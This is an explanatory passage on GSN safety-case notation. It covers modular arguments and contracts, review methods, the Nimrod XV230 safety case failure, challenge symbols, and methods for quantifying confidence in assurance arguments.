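They also trained a second model to judge whether evidence supports a claim. It was right 88% of the time, but the test set had no more than 30 pairs. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review existing GSN cases and found that people still needed to refine the reviews. None of these experiments used a leading model of late 2026, so they are a poor guide to what is possible now. Newer models may well write better arguments, but a count of references or matching boxes would not show whether they do.

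### Dividing an argument into modules

Patterns are for reusing the form of an argument, while modules let a finished part be reused or replaced. The need for modules came from aircraft electronics, where each function traditionally had its own computer. Around 2000, manufacturers were moving to integrated modular avionics, in which several functions share computers and a manufacturer can change one program without replacing the rest. With a single undivided safety case, every such change could reopen the whole argument. In a 2001 York technical report, Kelly described how to build a safety case from separate parts.

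A module holds one part of the argument. If it relies on a claim that another module supports, it shows the claim as an away goal, a rectangle with the other module's name in its lower part. The away goal repeats the original wording exactly, and the supporting argument stays in the other module. A small module symbol marks an element as public, which means other modules may refer to it.

A module's interface lists what the module offers, what it needs from elsewhere, and the context and assumptions that go with each. A supplier can publish a short interface and keep the rest of the argument private, either to protect trade secrets or to spare the reader unnecessary detail. The supplier can also give different customers different interfaces.

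An away goal links one module to another by name. For parts that may change, the author can instead mark a goal "to be supported by contract" without naming the module that supports it. A separate contract, written as a table or a small GSN argument, records which goals support which and why their contexts are compatible. When the supporting module changes, the author updates the contract and can leave the supported module as it is.

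### Replacing a computer

Suppose the fuel control software shares a computer with the braking software and three other programs. Its module needs support for the claim that the software receives processor time every 10 milliseconds. The computer's module supports this claim for every program, provided there are no more than six. A contract connects the two modules. The manufacturer then fits a faster computer from another supplier, with its own module.

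The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group prescribes four checks for any contract. First, the goals must match, and here they do, because the new supplier also promises processor time every 10 milliseconds. Second, the contexts must be compatible, including any context inherited from higher up in each argument. The new supplier's promise holds for at most four programs, but the aircraft runs five, so the contract fails. Third, every cross-reference must lead to something that exists. Fourth, the support must be sufficient.

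Even after the supplier has raised the limit to five programs, other parts of the safety case need attention:

| Part of the argument | Check again? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The new computer's module | Yes, all of it | The argument and evidence are new |
| Contracts with fuel control, braking and the other three programs | Yes | All of them relied on the old computer |
| Timing tests inside the fuel control module | Yes | The tests ran on the old processor |
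| The argument that the rules for opening and closing the fuel valve are correct | No | The rules are the same on any computer |
| The list of system hazards | Yes | The new computer may fail in new ways |
| Modules for equipment with no connection to the computer | No | Nothing they rely on has changed |

The timing tests are the easiest to miss, because they are in a module that nobody has edited. The working group gives mismatched processor speeds as an example of a subtle conflict. In its simpler example, one module requires a property to hold seven days a week and another establishes it only from Monday to Friday, so the two arguments together do not support the claim, even though each may be sound.

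This is the main risk of dividing an argument, and the working group calls the recording of context "perhaps the most critical aspect" of using modules well. Whoever links to an away goal asserts that the two contexts are consistent. That is hard to judge when GSN is unclear about what a context means, as Graydon found, and harder when the authors work for different companies. Checklists help with familiar conflicts such as mismatched units, but the checks in a contract can cover only what the authors wrote down. If the new supplier had never recorded the limit of four programs, all four checks could have passed, and the manufacturer would have had no chance to notice if the supplier's argument was private.

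## How to review a GSN argument, and what the notation cannot show

A GSN diagram records what its author asserts, and someone else has to decide whether to believe it. In 2007 Kelly published a review method with four steps, followed by an audit of the evidence. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group includes this method in version 3 of the standard.

| Stage | What the reviewer asks | A typical fault |
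|---|---|---|
| 1. Comprehension | What are the claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence? | A claim written as a strategy |
| 2. Well-formedness | Is the structure connected, supported and free of loops? | A goal with nothing under it, or evidence with no clear role |
| 3. Expressive sufficiency | Has the author explained enough for a reader to follow? | A missing strategy or an undefined term |
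| 4. Criticism and defeat | Are the premises strong enough for the conclusion? | A conclusion about all hazards with evidence about some |
| Audit of the evidence | Does the evidence exist, show what the author claims and deserve trust? | A "closed" hazard that is still open in the hazard log |

The steps get harder, and a reviewer who cannot complete one should usually stop there. An argument may look weak at step four only because its author explained it badly, which is a problem to resolve in step three.

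The working group suggests automating only some of the checks in step two. A drawing tool can follow the arrows in the factory press argument and report that goal G9, about tampering with the cage, has no support. It would pass the weak branch under G8, the goal about the cage itself, because every goal there has support. A reviewer has to read the sentences to notice the weakness. Language models can also read them, but people still had to refine the reviews in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

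Step four needs the most knowledge of the system. Two analyses that seem to support a claim independently may rely on the same flawed model. Tests of one software version may not be relevant to the next, and evidence that a company followed a good process is only indirect evidence about its product. A claim can also be too narrow to be useful, such as "The system is safe on Tuesdays". A deliberately pessimistic analysis that only just meets a requirement may be more persuasive than an optimistic one that meets it easily. The working group advises reviewers to name the specific fault, since "lack of coverage" is more useful to the author than "insufficient argument".

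In the audit, the reviewer checks what the documents contain, whether competent people produced them, whether anyone independent checked them, and whether the software tools involved were reliable. If a report is full of small mistakes, its main result deserves less trust.

Review is cheaper early in a project, when a company can still change its strategy. Regulators rarely approve an incomplete argument, so the most a company can expect at that stage is what the working group calls a "non-negative" response, meaning that nobody has found a serious flaw so far. The company can also review its own case, using people who did not write it, and the engineers who know the system best are often the hardest to convince.

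### Rebuttal and undercutting

A reviewer also has to think about what the author left out. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that omissions are harder to find than faults in the written argument. A fact outside the argument can damage it in two ways.

A rebuttal supports the opposite claim. If a safety case includes the claim that a failure has never occurred, an incident report describing that failure is a rebuttal. Undercutting attacks the step from premises to conclusion. In the working group's example, the premise is that a vehicle is travelling at 80 mph, and the conclusion is that the driver is breaking the speed limit. If the vehicle turns out to be on a private road, the premise is still true but no longer supports the conclusion.

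Someone can always think of another circumstance that would undercut a safety argument, so reviewers have to judge which ones are worth pursuing. They also have to watch for inconsistent terms. Elsewhere in version 3, "rebuttal" means a challenge that comes with its own argument and "undercutting" means a challenge from a piece of evidence, whatever the target. The working group admits the inconsistency in two footnotes and promises to resolve it in the next version.

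### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a very hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case that declared it safe, which had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, London Review of Books).

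Haddon-Cave (2017) revisited the main failings in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers. The aircraft's manufacturer had written the safety case without involving anyone from the fleet's base, and few people there knew it existed. The handover took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. According to the executive summary, reprinted as Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, 40% of the hazards were still "Open" and another 30% "Unclassified". The fatal hazard was among those nobody had dealt with properly. Fuel and hot pipes were close together in a bay with no fire suppression, but the people involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was "safe anyway".

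The Review found that XV230 would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper care. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) cites this finding as support for the view that safety cases are crucial. The finding is good evidence that careful work on this safety case would have saved lives, since anyone who looked could have found the danger, but it is weaker evidence about safety cases in general, because an inquiry into a crash examines only a safety case that failed.

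Some of the criticism applied to military safety cases in general. Consultants with little practical knowledge of an aircraft produced large amounts of paperwork, including "outsized" GSN charts. Auditors checked the process and not the substance, so they could approve a case whose argument nobody had tested. Safety case writers set out to argue that an aircraft was safe, which became a self-fulfilling prophecy, when they should have asked what might make it unsafe.

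The Review did find GSN useful, and in a 2017 speech Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. But the speech included two cautions about GSN. The first was that an author who starts from the goal of proving a system safe can end up choosing the logic to fit the answer. This is a fair caution, although Haddon-Cave put it rather inaccurately, describing the top goal as part of a fault-tree analysis that aims to prove the system "fault free", which is not what a GSN goal claims. The second was that charts can be yards long, and that people find false comfort in complexity.

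Habli and Kelly, two of GSN's own developers, had similar worries. In 2007 they distinguished between a safety case and a depiction of one, and Haddon-Cave quoted their warning that a diagram can create "an illusion of truth". In 2008 Kelly added that nobody can judge an argument by the number of boxes or colours. His example was a goal stating that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated, with the hazard log as its evidence, when the real position is more complicated. An auditor who read the log would find the discrepancy.

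Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases". He agreed with McDermid and Kelly that the claim should be "the risks are controlled" rather than "the system is safe". This wording may encourage authors to look for risks, but they can still choose favourable evidence for either claim. A UK military manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, now has a chapter on the pitfalls of safety cases that draws on the example of the Nimrod aircraft.

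### Drawing the case against

Early GSN had a "problem" box for noting evidence against a goal. Version 3 replaces it with a fuller set of symbols for challenges. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group referred to Haddon-Cave's criticisms of bias when it introduced these symbols. A dashed line with an open arrowhead runs from a goal or solution to whatever it challenges. A cross marks anything that a challenge has defeated.

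Suppose a report describes how an operator's sleeve caught in the drive belts of a press through a gap in the cage. The reviewer adds the report as a solution, draws a dashed arrow from it to G3 (the claim that the drive-machinery hazard is sufficiently mitigated) and crosses out G3. The engineers then discover that the report is about a different model of press. Their new evidence should challenge the dashed arrow, because nothing is wrong with the report itself. If that challenge succeeds, the cross moves to the arrow and G3 stands again. In the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's example process, a challenge defeats its target as soon as somebody draws it, but a company may choose to treat it as an open question first.

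When several goals support another, all the arrows belong to one step of reasoning, so a reviewer can't challenge a single arrow. The reviewer has to add a strategy, if there isn't one already, and challenge that. GSN also has no rule for how far a defeat spreads up the diagram. Experts decide this, and the working group suggests they write down their reasons in the accompanying text.

Authors may keep the challenges, including any doubts they have decided to accept, in the finished diagram or move them elsewhere. Moving them makes the diagram cleaner, but a reader who sees only the diagram sees a one-sided argument again.

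Engineers do use challenges in practice, though not necessarily with these symbols. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How Do Practitioners Gain Confidence in Assurance Cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. Among the methods they mentioned most often were peer review, checklists and looking for "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might fail.

### What a support arrow means

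Version 3 contains two accounts of how goals support one another. In the formal definition, the truth of the sub-goals "is sufficient to establish" the goal above them. That reads like a deductive argument, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion. In the guidance on reviewing, safety arguments are "generally inductive", which means that the premises only make the conclusion probable. In the speeding driver example, the private road proves the author's assertion false under the formal definition, but under the guidance it is the kind of exception that such arguments always allow.

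Core GSN has no symbol for how strong the support for a claim is. An arrow to ten years of flight records looks the same as an arrow to one afternoon's test. An author also can't show that either of two strands of argument would be enough alone, because GSN's definition requires both. The choice symbol in patterns doesn't help, since it only governs which strands the author must include.

One of the working group's own examples shows this difficulty. Three goals support a parent goal, and could represent arguments about the product, the process and experience in the field. A challenge defeats one of them, and the experts decide that the parent is still valid but has weaker support. The decision is sensible, but the author had asserted only that all three goals together were enough, so nothing in the original diagram showed that two would be.

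A reviewer who checks sub-goals one at a time might find nothing to object to, even when there is substantial doubt that all of them are true. Suppose a goal is certain to be true if its three sub-goals are, and each sub-goal is 95% likely. If the sub-goals are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. If they may be related in some unknown way, the worst case comes from adding the three 5% doubts to get 15%, so the chance is at least 85%. With ten such sub-goals, the chance that all are true is about 60% if they are independent, and at least 50% in any case.

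Suppose a goal has two independent strands of support, each 95% likely to succeed. The chance that the goal is supported is about 90% if it needs both strands and 99.75% if either is enough. Both arguments have the same diagram in core GSN. If the strands instead share a flawed model, the 99.75% could fall to 95%, because the second strand might fail whenever the first does.

### Separate arguments for confidence

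*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposes putting the reasons for trusting a safety argument in a separate confidence argument, because mixing the two had produced long arguments in which the safety claims were hard to find. A small solid square, the assurance claim point (ACP), marks where each confidence argument attaches to the safety argument.

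The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group illustrates assurance claim points (ACPs) with an imaginary insulin pump. The main diagram has one goal, one strategy and four pieces of context, one of which is the pump's design documentation. An ACP on the document leads to an argument that it is trustworthy. An ACP on the link to the document leads to an argument that it is the appropriate document here.

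Each confidence argument contains a list of the remaining gaps in knowledge and the reasons they are acceptable. For trustworthiness, one gap is that the word processor might have corrupted the document. The author accepts this gap because nobody has reported such faults, and testing the real pump would reveal a mistake anyway. For appropriateness, the gap is that patients might alter their pumps, so that the document no longer describes them. The author replies that there are no reports of tampering, and that the pump's own checks would very probably detect it and raise an alarm.

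The replies about testing and alarms are more convincing than the ones about missing reports, since patients who tamper with a pump may well not report it. The larger worry is the amount of work, because the diagram has six elements and nine ACPs, so the author has to write nine more arguments, each of which could raise new doubts. A reader who has to assess the reliability of a word processor may have less attention left for the hazards. Authors would do better to save ACPs for places where a mistake would change the decision.

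### Putting a number on confidence

Other researchers have tried to calculate confidence. Typically, an expert assigns a number to each piece of evidence and each step of the argument, and a formula combines these into a number for the top goal. Many methods use Bayesian networks, which work with probabilities, or Dempster-Shafer theory, which distinguishes evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence.

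Graydon and Holloway (2017) examined twelve such methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. The inventors had mostly supported their methods with an example that gave a reasonable-looking answer. Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods could also give implausible answers, and concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system.

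A formula that averages confidence across an argument's strands can hide a serious weakness. Suppose an argument covers ten deadly hazards, with 99% confidence for nine of them and 10% for the last. The average is about 90%, which sounds good, but the system is probably not safe. Multiplying would avoid that mistake, but would be far too pessimistic for strands that back each other up. The right formula depends on how the strands combine, which core GSN does not record.

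Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, a founder of Adelard, replied in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022). They accept that no single number can express confidence. Their reviewer first checks that the argument is logically sound, with steps as close to deductive as possible, and looks for defeaters. The reviewer only then uses probabilities to help weigh the evidence and the remaining doubts. This answers part of the objection, because a high score can no longer hide a broken step. The probabilities still need validation, though, because they come from expert judgement and somebody would have to test how good that judgement is.

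Herd, Kelly and colleagues published the latest proposal in May 2026. It is for a compositional semantics, in which fixed rules determine the confidence in a whole argument from the confidence in its parts. This would remove the ambiguity about what an arrow means for the calculation, but the result could be no more reliable than the confidence values used to calculate it.

The people who write safety cases have yet to accept most of this work. Those Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about numerical ones. They said that methods for assessing confidence added work, came with poor guidance and gave results that were hard to interpret, and some doubted whether the methods could be trusted. Nineteen interviews can't show how common these views are, but the doubts about trust match what Graydon and Holloway found.

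In *Assurance via Workflow+ Modelling and Conformance* (2019), Diskin, Annable and colleagues object that GSN-style arguments leave the underlying data mostly implicit. The press argument, for instance, refers to a list of hazards without showing which analysis produced it or which version of the design the analysts used. Diskin and colleagues would instead model the safety work itself, with the inputs and outputs of each task and the relationships between them, and derive the argument from that model. They conclude that GSN does not fulfil its promises, although they were comparing it with their own method. Such a model should make it easier to notice that an inspector had used an out-of-date drawing, but it would still omit any hazard the analysts had never thought of, such as fragments flying from a broken tool.
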